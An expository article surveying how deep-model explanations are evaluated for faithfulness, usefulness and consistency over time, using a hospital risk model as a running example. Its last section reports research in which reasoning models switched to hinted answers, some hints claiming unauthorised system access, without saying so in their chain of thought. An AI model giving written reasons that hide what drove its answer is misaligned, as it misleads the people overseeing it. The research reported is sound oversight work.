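# Explaining deep models faithfully, consistently over time and usefully: what research has yet to solve

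## What must an explanation of a deep model do?

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights, sometimes billions of them, are set by a training procedure rather than by engineers. The procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. These networks label images and video, write text, and estimate risks for patients and borrowers. An explanation is any account of why such a network produced a particular output. People ask for one when something depends on the answer, as when a doctor has to decide whether to act on a warning or an engineer has to find out why a prediction went wrong.

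Anyone with access to a network can print every weight and every activation (the number a unit produces for a given input), but not what those numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives two reasons why the numbers are hard to interpret. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so no design document lists what each part does. A single unit also often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply label the units one by one. Testing the network from outside does not reveal how it works, because two networks can compute identical outputs in radically different ways.

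Suppose a hospital model scores each patient's risk of deterioration every hour, using vital signs, laboratory results and treatment records. The figures below are hypothetical, but *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar model, which produces a sequence of risk estimates and alerts a clinician when the estimate rises. Many new events may have accumulated since she last saw the patient. The explanation has to attribute the rise to a few of them, quickly enough for her to decide whether to change the treatment.

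### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If a patient's predicted risk rises from 12 to 31 per cent, an attribution might assign 11 of the 19 points to falling blood pressure, 6 to a blood test and 2 to everything else. An attribution drawn over an image, a video frame or a time series is called a saliency map. Scores on single inputs can miss how inputs work together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. Word scores might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA" without showing that the name in the claim matched the name in the evidence.

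Internal concepts are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name. In the hospital, the concept might be kidney failure, which affects several readings at once, so a ranking of single readings can miss it. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) sets out tests for whether a model that makes continuous predictions from patient records encodes a concept, whether the concept is present in a given case, and whether it influences the prediction.

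A circuit is a set of internal components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of two attention heads that together let a language model pick up a pattern from the text it has just received. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text.

Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences, such as "risk rose because blood pressure fell after the two o'clock dose". A language model can generate them after its answer or before it, as intermediate reasoning text called a chain of thought. Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but developers can train a text generator to imitate explanations that people wrote, and that training does not ensure that the sentences describe the computation behind the prediction.

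### Faithfulness, usefulness and temporal consistency

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output; some papers call it fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge's mistake has legal consequences. They also reject human opinion as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

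In the hospital, an explanation can convince a doctor without being faithful to the model. She expects a high lactate result to signal danger, so she will believe an explanation that shows "lactate". But suppose the model has learned that staff order lactate tests at night mainly for patients they already worry about. The score then rose because someone ordered the test, whatever the result. A faithful explanation would show the order, which would look odd to her.

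The definition of faithfulness still leaves room for disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the various tests share a core idea but differ in choices that idea does not settle, such as which comparison to use. The explanation for a patient's 31 per cent risk may depend on whether the comparison is a healthy patient or the same patient an hour earlier. Sun adds that every test relies on a proxy because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the computation and therefore loses some of it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, instead of passing or failing it.

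An explanation's usefulness is how much it measurably improves a person's performance on a task. Barez and colleagues define one version of it as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability without it. The same subtraction applies to other tasks. If nurses judge 70 per cent of alerts correctly on their own and 76 per cent with explanations, the explanations improve those nurses' accuracy on that task by six percentage points. Different tasks can also call for different explanations. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a patient who wants to lower a cardiac risk with a scientist who studies protein interactions. The patient will act on whatever the explanation lists, so the list should be short and free of false entries. The scientist can weed out false entries but is harmed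 more by omissions.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust an answer more when its highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

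The remaining demand is temporal consistency, which means that an explanation changes over time only when, and about as much as, the model's reasons change. A model's "reasons" are the inputs and internal computations that caused its output. Smoothness is the similarity of successive explanations, whether or not the reasons changed. It is easier to measure because it requires only the explanations, and researchers sometimes use it as the standard. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a temporal score that reaches 1 when attributions evolve perfectly smoothly and drops when they jump. The justification is that the process behind the data usually evolves smoothly too, except at events such as anomalies. That may be reasonable for load forecasting, but a hospital runs its model to catch such events, when the model's reasons may change abruptly and the score would penalize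 an explanation for reflecting that change.

Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of a model from the sensitivity of its explanation. If a model's output changes quickly, a faithful explanation of it may have to change quickly too. But an explanation can also change faster than the model does. Raw gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, tend to be noisy in this way.

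Clinical researchers have instead defined consistency in terms of the patient. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) adopts the criterion that explanations should reflect only relevant clinical variability. That is sensible for the whole system, but it mixes the question of whether the model responds only to relevant changes with the question of whether the explanation describes the model accurately. If the hospital model reacts to the hour at which staff order a test, the explanation should show this clinically irrelevant change, and the fault lies with the model.

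Explanations that were perfectly faithful at every hour would also be consistent over time. But real explanations are approximations, and small, unrelated errors at each hour make them fluctuate even when the model's reasons do not change. Consistency does not guarantee faithfulness either. A method that always attributes the effect of blood pressure to heart rate would be wrong every time, even if its explanations changed exactly in step with the model's reasons.

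### Three time scales

A single input can span time, as do the frames of a video, the hourly readings of a patient or the words of a text. The model stays fixed while the data change, so the reasons for its predictions may legitimately change at any step. Users often want that change explained. *DynSurvX* (2026) presents an attribution method for models that predict the time until a clinical event. Its motivation is the need to know which factors drive a change in the prediction, as well as how the prediction changes.

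If someone reruns an explanation method on the same model and input, perhaps with another seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), any difference between the results comes from the method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents such differences for SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP scores each feature of an input by its average effect when added to different subsets of the other features. With 40 features there are more than a trillion subsets, so practical versions sample some of them. For one loan applicant whom a credit model rejected with high confidence, one run highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history, but the top factors varied substantially between reruns on the same trained model.

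Data and model versions change over months or years. The hospital might begin to admit older patients, which is a case of drift (change over time in the data a deployed model receives), or retrain the model on last year's records. The reasons for a model's predictions can then change even if its accuracy does not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers update a model after deployment, an existing evaluation describes the earlier version, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may have changed while the measured performance has not.

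Some researchers ask for more agreement between models than this allows. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) defines consistency partly as giving the same explanation to two models that produce the same output for the same input, whatever their architecture. This makes sense for attributions if the models agree on every possible input, because their outputs then depend on the inputs in the same way. It cannot hold in general for circuits, because the models may use different components to produce the same output.

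Repeatability has to come first, because the other comparisons depend on it. Suppose the hospital explains the model's score for the same test patient's record in January and June, and blood pressure accounts for 40 per cent of the total attribution in January and 25 per cent in June. If two runs on the same January afternoon gave 40 and 24 per cent, another January run might have produced the June figure, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model's reasons changed. If twenty January runs all fell between 39 and 41 per cent, the drop needs investigating.

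*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* runs a simple check by explaining the same input several times with different seeds and averaging the similarity between the original explanation and the reruns. One similarity measure compares the directions of the two lists of scores, another compares their rank orders, and both range from −1 to 1. Fixing the seed would make every run identical, but it would only hide the disagreement, because the choice of seed is arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* notes that standard deviations across runs do not by themselves show whether the variation is substantial. For example, a spread of three points may be harmless for one patient but may swap the first and second reasons for another.

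### Four cases

Once the method is repeatable, a comparison between two moments, such as the hospital scores at three and four o'clock, has four possible outcomes.

| | The explanation stays the same | The explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's reasons stay the same** | Correct. Blood pressure drives both scores, and the explanation shows blood pressure twice. | Error, a false change. Blood pressure drives both scores, but the explanation moves from blood pressure to heart rate. |
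| **The model's reasons change** | Error, a missed change. Low oxygen has replaced blood pressure as the driver, but the explanation still shows blood pressure. | Correct. Low oxygen has replaced blood pressure, and the explanation moves with it. |

A false change leads the doctor to pursue a problem that the model did not respond to. A missed change leaves her treating the previous hour's problem, and it is harder to notice because a steady explanation looks trustworthy. Smoothness scores are good for everything in the left-hand column, including the missed change, and bad for everything in the right-hand column, including the correct update.

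The reasons for a risk score can change even if the score stays at 31 per cent, for example when blood pressure recovers while oxygen falls. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness exclude this possibility because they rely on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They record the assumption without defending it. Where the assumption is false, a test that relies on it counts a correct update to the explanation as a fault.

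Sorting a real comparison into one of the four cases requires finding out whether the reasons changed. The usual test is to intervene on an input or an internal activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, the hospital could put the three o'clock oxygen reading back into the four o'clock record and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, oxygen was probably not the new reason for it, although another reading that carries the same information could mask oxygen's effect.

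### Where researchers joined the demands

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, proposed consistency across space and time as a criterion alongside faithfulness, and a method for producing steadier saliency maps. They wanted the explanation of a recognised action to follow the person or object involved from frame to frame. They also saw that this could conflict with faithfulness. A model recognising a gymnastics routine, for example, may not rely on the gymnast in every frame, because of a cut or a moving edge, so a faithful map may jump and a steady one may misrepresent the model. Because their criterion follows the object in the scene, it coincides with temporal consistency only while the model relies on that object.

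Two years later, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, set out a longer list for any application in which people use a model's predictions directly in their decisions. They named five needs:

- Real-time: the explanation arrives within seconds, not tens of minutes.
- Accurate: it reflects the network's decision process, or at least carries a level of confidence.
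- Actionable: it helps the people who deploy the model to take appropriate action.
- Human-interpretable: a broad audience beyond computer scientists can understand it.
- Consistent: it stays consistent across similar cases or contexts, and explanations in a time series "should not drastically differ".

Accuracy in this list corresponds to faithfulness. Speed, actionability and interpretability make an explanation likely to be useful, but it could have all three and still not improve anyone's decisions. The wording on consistency is closer to smoothness, since it makes no exception for a model whose reasons have changed drastically. Swamy and colleagues also complain in one sentence that explanations vary with the random seed and with the time step. Variation with the seed is always a defect of the method, but explanations that differ between time steps may correctly reflect a real change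 in the model's reasons.

They proposed building networks that are interpretable by design instead of explaining finished networks from outside. They say that neither of their two proposals meets all five needs. In the first, the network uses only a selected group of inputs for each case, which makes the explanation immediate and, they argue, certain to be accurate, but whether anyone can act on it depends on the inputs. The second compares snapshots of a model during training and is too slow for real-time use. Jacovi and Goldberg had already cautioned that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other explanation. Their example was attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another, for which later work had cast doubt on such a claim.

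## How can we tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Nobody has the true explanation of a network's output to compare a proposed one with. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that writing it down would take the very knowledge of the model's internal reasoning that the explanation is meant to supply. We also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. If a saliency map for the label "bird" highlights the sky, the model may have relied on the sky, or the map may be wrong. A map that highlights the bird could also be wrong, because the model may have relied on the sky.

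Researchers have to rely on proxies for faithfulness, and most of these measure how the model responds to a change the evaluator chose rather than why it gave its original output. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which measures to use.

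### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

The most direct test deletes inputs one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred image, and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so the output should rise early. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten tests of this general kind in a shared notation. Six use only the order of the inputs. The other four use the explanation's scores and check whether the total score of the deleted inputs rises and falls with the change in output.

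For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 that evaluators still use. Both start from a rationale, which is a set of words offered as the reason for a prediction. If p is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, the measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it should weaken the prediction. It also has a low sufficiency score, because the rationale alone should support the prediction nearly as well as the whole text does.

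### Backup inputs and backup pathways

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2). Both inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0.

| Deleted | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max(1, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| x1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| x2 | max(1, 0) = 1 | 0 |
| Both | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model has two inputs, both present, and either one alone is enough to raise its output from 0 to 1. Deleting one input at a time leaves the output unchanged, so this method scores both as irrelevant, although together they account for the whole output. SHAP gives each input one half, because it averages over the two orders in which they can be added, and in each order the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

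The example is a problem for the test as well as the explanation. Some attribution methods score inputs by deleting them one at a time, which in this case changes nothing, so their scores are zero. If the evaluator also deletes one input at a time, these scores match the measured changes perfectly, and the explanation passes even though it attributes the output to nothing. The half-and-half scores do worse on this test, although they at least show that the inputs matter.

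Redundancy of this kind is common. A hospital may record blood pressure from both an arm cuff and a line in the artery, and a model that receives both readings can lose either one without much effect. Redundancy also occurs inside networks. Researchers sometimes erase information about a property from a layer's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may normally use that information even if its behaviour stays the same, because another copy of it or another pathway can take over.

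Deleting inputs or components in groups would expose the backups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss the components behind a behaviour that any one of three pathways can produce.

### Inputs the model never saw

Most networks need a value in every position, so an evaluator cannot leave an input out and must replace it, usually with random noise, a fixed value such as zero or the average, or a value interpolated from its neighbours. A blood pressure of zero describes a patient without circulation. An average blood pressure looks more reasonable, but next to a very high lactate result it may be a combination that no patient in the training data had. The model's output on such a record may change because the record is strange rather than because the model lost information it was using, and a deletion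 test cannot separate the two effects. Replacing a word or a patch of an image raises the same problem, since the model can respond to the gap itself.

ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with this by training a new model. The evaluator uses the explanation method to rank the inputs in every example, then removes the same share of top-ranked inputs from each. The evaluator then trains a new network on the reduced data and measures how much accuracy drops. Because this network is trained on data containing the values substituted for the removed inputs, those values are no longer unfamiliar to it.

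However, the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose the cuff and the arterial line always agree in the hospital's data, and the original model used only the cuff. A faithful explanation ranks the cuff first. Once the evaluator removes the cuff reading, the retrained model learns from the arterial line instead, accuracy stays the same, and the faithful explanation scores poorly. ROAR measures how much a model could learn about the correct answer from the deleted inputs but not from the remaining ones. This is evidence about the data, and only indirectly about what the original model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* leaves ROAR out of its common framework because the framework covers tests of a fixed model. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because each share of deleted inputs needs its own training run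 for each explanation method.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps with what they called sanity checks. In one check, the evaluator makes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random ones, and makes the map again for the same image. Random weights contain nothing the network learned from its data, so if the map hardly changes, it cannot have been showing what the network learned. It might only trace the outlines of objects, which would be enough to make it look sensible. Barez and colleagues cite the 2018 work for the finding that gradient-based saliency maps can highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive.

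This check can rule out a method but cannot confirm that one is faithful. A program that turned the weights into a random-looking pattern would pass, because it would produce a completely different picture for every set of weights, but those pictures would explain nothing.

### Intervening inside the network

Explanations that refer to internal components need interventions on those components. Barez and colleagues set out a group of formulas for this purpose. Let S be a set of components, x an input and M a measure of the behaviour in question, such as the probability of the correct answer. The effect of S is what the behaviour loses when the evaluator replaces the activations of S with reference values and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

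effect(S, x) = M(intact model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced)

An attribution method also gives S a score for each input. Agreement between the two is their correlation over many inputs:

agreement = ρ(score(S, x), effect(S, x))

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1. It does not depend on the scale of the scores, so scores that are always twice the true effect still give ρ = 1. If the scores are meant to estimate the effect, the evaluator should also report the average absolute difference between the scores and the true effects.

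*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the effect of steering each feature, which means pushing its activation up or down. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people can try to name. In the part of the study that used a linear model, SHAP's scores correlated at 0.26 with the features' importance as measured by steering, which leaves more than nine-tenths of the variance unexplained. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights did much better on direction, at 0.41. A user could therefore learn a little from these SHAP scores about which features matter, but nothing about the direction of their effects.

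The result also depended on where the evaluator intervened. SHAP scored higher when the steering affected only the last position in the text, the position the attributions described, than when it affected every position. An explanation can therefore look less faithful than it is when the test doesn't match what the explanation describes.

Circuits make a stronger claim than scores do, because they are supposed to produce the behaviour. Two formulas divide that claim into parts:

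necessity = 1 − (average M with S replaced) ÷ (average M of the intact model)

sufficiency = (average M with everything except S replaced) ÷ (average M of the intact model)

High sufficiency is good here, unlike in DeYoung's measure. In the max example, x1 alone has a necessity of 1 − 1/1 = 0 and a sufficiency of 1/1 = 1. Both inputs together have a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. A set that is sufficient but not necessary has a backup, and we need both numbers to detect it.

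High values of both do not guarantee a good explanation. The last layer of a network, for example, is necessary for everything the network does. Barez and colleagues add specificity, which is the effect of S on the target behaviour as a share of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. They also compare each circuit with random sets of components of the same size, because removing enough components from any network will damage it.

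The choice of reference values matters as much here as it does when deleting inputs. Researchers often copy the activations from a run on another real input, called the counterfactual input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, uses this approach because each component then takes only values that occur on real inputs. The combination of copied and original activations may still be one that no real input produces. The counterfactual also partly determines what the test measures. If it replaces the correct name in a sentence with a random one, the test shows how the model comes to prefer the correct name to a random one, but not everything involved in producing the name.

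### Why the tests disagree

Researchers noticed well before 2025 that the tests give different answers. Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlate only weakly with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts their finding that the method that came first on one measure often came last on another, and that some measures depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. A 2023 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, claimed that explanations added after training are consistently unfaithful for large networks trained in the standard way. The talk defined a faithful score as one that indicates how much the output changes when the evaluator removes that input. By this definition, both inputs in the max example should score zero, because removing either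 one alone leaves the output unchanged. Whether explanations of large networks count as faithful therefore depends partly on how much redundancy the networks contain.

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when both are applied correctly. Suppose a model computes its probability as 0.6 × max(x1, x2) + 0.3 × x3, and all three inputs are 1, so it outputs 0.9. One explanation selects x1 and another selects x3.

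| Selected input | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output from it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks x3 above x1 because nothing else can replace x3, while sufficiency ranks x1 higher because x1 supports more of the output by itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity.

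Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation's scores predict and the actual change. The evaluator chooses which input changes to average over, and that choice can also reverse which explanation has the lower error. The earlier example, max(x1, x2) with both inputs at 1, shows this. If the evaluator deletes one input at a time, the output doesn't change, so scores of zero have an error of 0, while scores of one half predict a change of one half and have an error of 1/4. If the evaluator deletes both inputs together, the output changes by 1, so the scores of one half have an error of 0 and the scores of zero have an error of 1.

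The size of the change to the input matters too. Where a network's output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even though removing the input would lower the output. A saliency map made from gradients can therefore be useless for predicting the effect of large changes, even when it is accurate about small ones.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* attributes many of these conflicts between criteria to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and uses the setting in which an explanation is given to make those choices. For example, lenders in the United States that refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which limits what a suitable test can reward. But when the paper applies this analysis to one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, it identifies choices that the setting does not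 justify.

That account is right about comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure different properties of an explanation. It is less reassuring about the undocumented settings that Tomsett and colleagues found. If a ranking of methods reverses when the evaluator fills deleted pixels with grey instead of black, and nobody can say why grey is better, we learn very little from the ranking about which methods are faithful.

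Guo and colleagues tried to remove the conflict instead. They proved that, under certain conditions, one set of attribution scores is the best possible on all ten of their tests, and they proposed using it as a substitute for the missing truth. They then trained a network to approximate these scores, and it achieved the highest overall faithfulness in their experiments. Some of that success was expected, because they trained the network to do well on the kind of measure they used to judge it. The proof also assumes that a single set of scores can correlate best with the measured changes for every collection of deletions. In the max example, no such set exists. Deleting nothing, then x1, then both changes the output by 0, 0 and 1, and scores match this perfectly only if x1 gets zero and x2 gets a positive score. If x2 is deleted first, x2 must get zero and x1 a positive score.

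### Many circuits can pass the same test

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without error and still be the wrong explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, using networks small enough to test every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1. An explanation has to identify which procedure the network uses and where in the network it is carried out.

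The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each one as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They tested these placements by copying internal states from one run to another and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

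Larger networks made the problem worse. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

These counts need careful reading because the circuit search tests only for sufficiency. It accepts any subnetwork that works, so some of the 85 may differ by little more than a spare connection. Redundancy explains some of the others. If a network has two interchangeable pathways, either could produce the output, so it would be a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit. Requiring necessity as well would rule out each pathway on its own and leave only circuits that include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter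 standard of this sort, under which an explanation must also justify what it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very small. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

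One reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for many engineering purposes. The argument is weaker for a hospital, which can only test a circuit on a sample of patients, because two circuits that give the same predictions for everyone in the sample can give different ones for the next patient.

### Networks with a known mechanism

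When a network's true mechanism is unknown, researchers can get around the problem by building a mechanism into a network themselves. Mueller and colleagues did this in one part of MIB, a benchmark that covers four tasks: arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The benchmark uses four existing language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. For the sentence-completion task, the researchers also trained a fifth network to work through a circuit they had specified.

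In the four ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, so MIB measures how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit recovers:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

The quantity m is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the answer that fits the counterfactual input. If the gap is 4 in the full model, −4 with every component replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, then f is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. MIB computes f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. One summary, CPR, is roughly the average of f. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that reduce m. The other, CMD, is the average distance of f from 1, so zero is best. CMD is a closer measure of faithfulness, since it also penalises a circuit that exceeds the full model's m.

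For the planted circuit, MIB reports the probability that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5. The table compares several methods' results on the planted circuit with their results for GPT-2 on the same kind of sentence.

| How the method scores each connection | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) |
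|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replace each connection in turn and measure the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimate the effect from gradients, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| The same, with counterfactual activations as replacements | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaged over steps between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaged over steps between the two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

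The method that measures each effect exactly did best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several at once. The second reason is the max problem again, but it cannot fully explain the result, because a method that considers many connections together scored 0.74 on the planted circuit, also below the best score.

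The two columns come from different networks, so comparing them does not prove that CMD ranks methods wrongly. CMD also replaces components with counterfactual activations, which favours methods that do the same. Even so, these results give no reason to assume that a method with a low CMD has found the right connections.

MIB's other part tests whether a model uses a particular internal variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. While the model computes 17 + 25, the evaluator replaces the supposed carry with the one from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the researchers have correctly located the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method trained to find such variables got the predicted answer in at most 65 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1, at the best layer, and 35 per cent in Gemma-2. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features did no better than the model's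 ordinary units. A poor result is hard to interpret, because the method may have missed the variable or the model may not add in that way.

Later entries improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods for finding circuits, submitted by three teams. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and reached the best CPR on GPT-2's name task, 2.43 against 2.30 for the best earlier method. Another found that a connection's score could be positive in one sample of a task and negative in another, and filtered out the unstable connections. Its approach matched or beat the earlier methods on several tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of a simple earlier method. The published results include no score on the planted circuit for any of the new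 methods, so the progress is on tests where the true answer is unknown.

### A faithfulness score with a known error

No faithfulness test comes with an estimate of how far its result may be from the true value. A laboratory that measures lactate can give such an estimate because it has checked its instrument against samples of known concentration. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty over a diverse set of inputs, which is worth doing because it shows how much the choice of inputs matters. For example, a circuit's necessity might be 0.60, with a range of 0.55 to 0.65 across repeated samples of patients. But the same circuit might score 0.30 with different replacement activations, and the reported range would not reflect that difference. Barez and colleagues also concede that their formulas are not the only correct ones and that the thresholds for a good score may have no theoretical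 basis.

To estimate the missing part of the error, researchers would need many networks whose mechanisms they know, so that they could compare each test's score with the actual mistakes in an explanation. MIB has one such network, for one task. That network has a single specified circuit, whereas the hardest cases for every test in this section are networks with several pathways to the same output. Even a large collection of networks with planted mechanisms would not show whether an error measured on them applies to a model that developed its own mechanisms in training. Until someone shows that it does, an evaluator can say that one explanation did better than another on a particular test, but not how accurately either describes what the model did.

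## Can a language model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Written reasons are the easiest explanations to believe without checking, because a language model's explanation usually reads well whether or not it is faithful. By contrast, people question a saliency map that highlights an empty patch of sky because it looks odd.

Suppose the hospital gives the patient's record to a language model, which rates the risk as high and writes that lactate is raised and blood pressure is falling. The doctor can check both statements against the record. Even if both are true, she can't tell from the record whether either finding caused the rating. The model may have rated the risk as high because a nurse's note in the same prompt described the patient as "very unwell".

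### Changing one factor in the prompt

The hospital could remove the nurse's note and run the model again. If the rating falls and the written reasons never mentioned the note, they left out something that affected the rating.

Researchers usually test a model's account of its reasons by adding a factor rather than removing one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credits the test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the evaluator checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to the original question and C after the researchers inserted metadata pointing to C. Its chain of thought did not mention relying on the metadata.

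The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose chain mentions the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, it acknowledges the hint 25 per cent of the time. But language models also vary their answers from run to run, so some switches would have happened without the hint. If 40 of the 200 switches happened by chance, and none of their chains mentioned the hint, the rate for the remaining switches would be 50 ÷ 160, or 31 per cent. The evaluator can estimate the number of chance switches by asking the original question several times without the hint. Rarely following hints does not make a model's chains of thought faithful, and it leaves too few switches to calculate a reliable rate.

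This test avoids one weakness of deleting pixels or laboratory results. A question with an extra sentence is still ordinary text, so the model is not reacting to a blank patch or an impossible reading. But the test covers only the factor that the evaluator chose, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

### Hints that reasoning models did not mention

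In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. The hints also ranged from fairly neutral, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, to more troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer.

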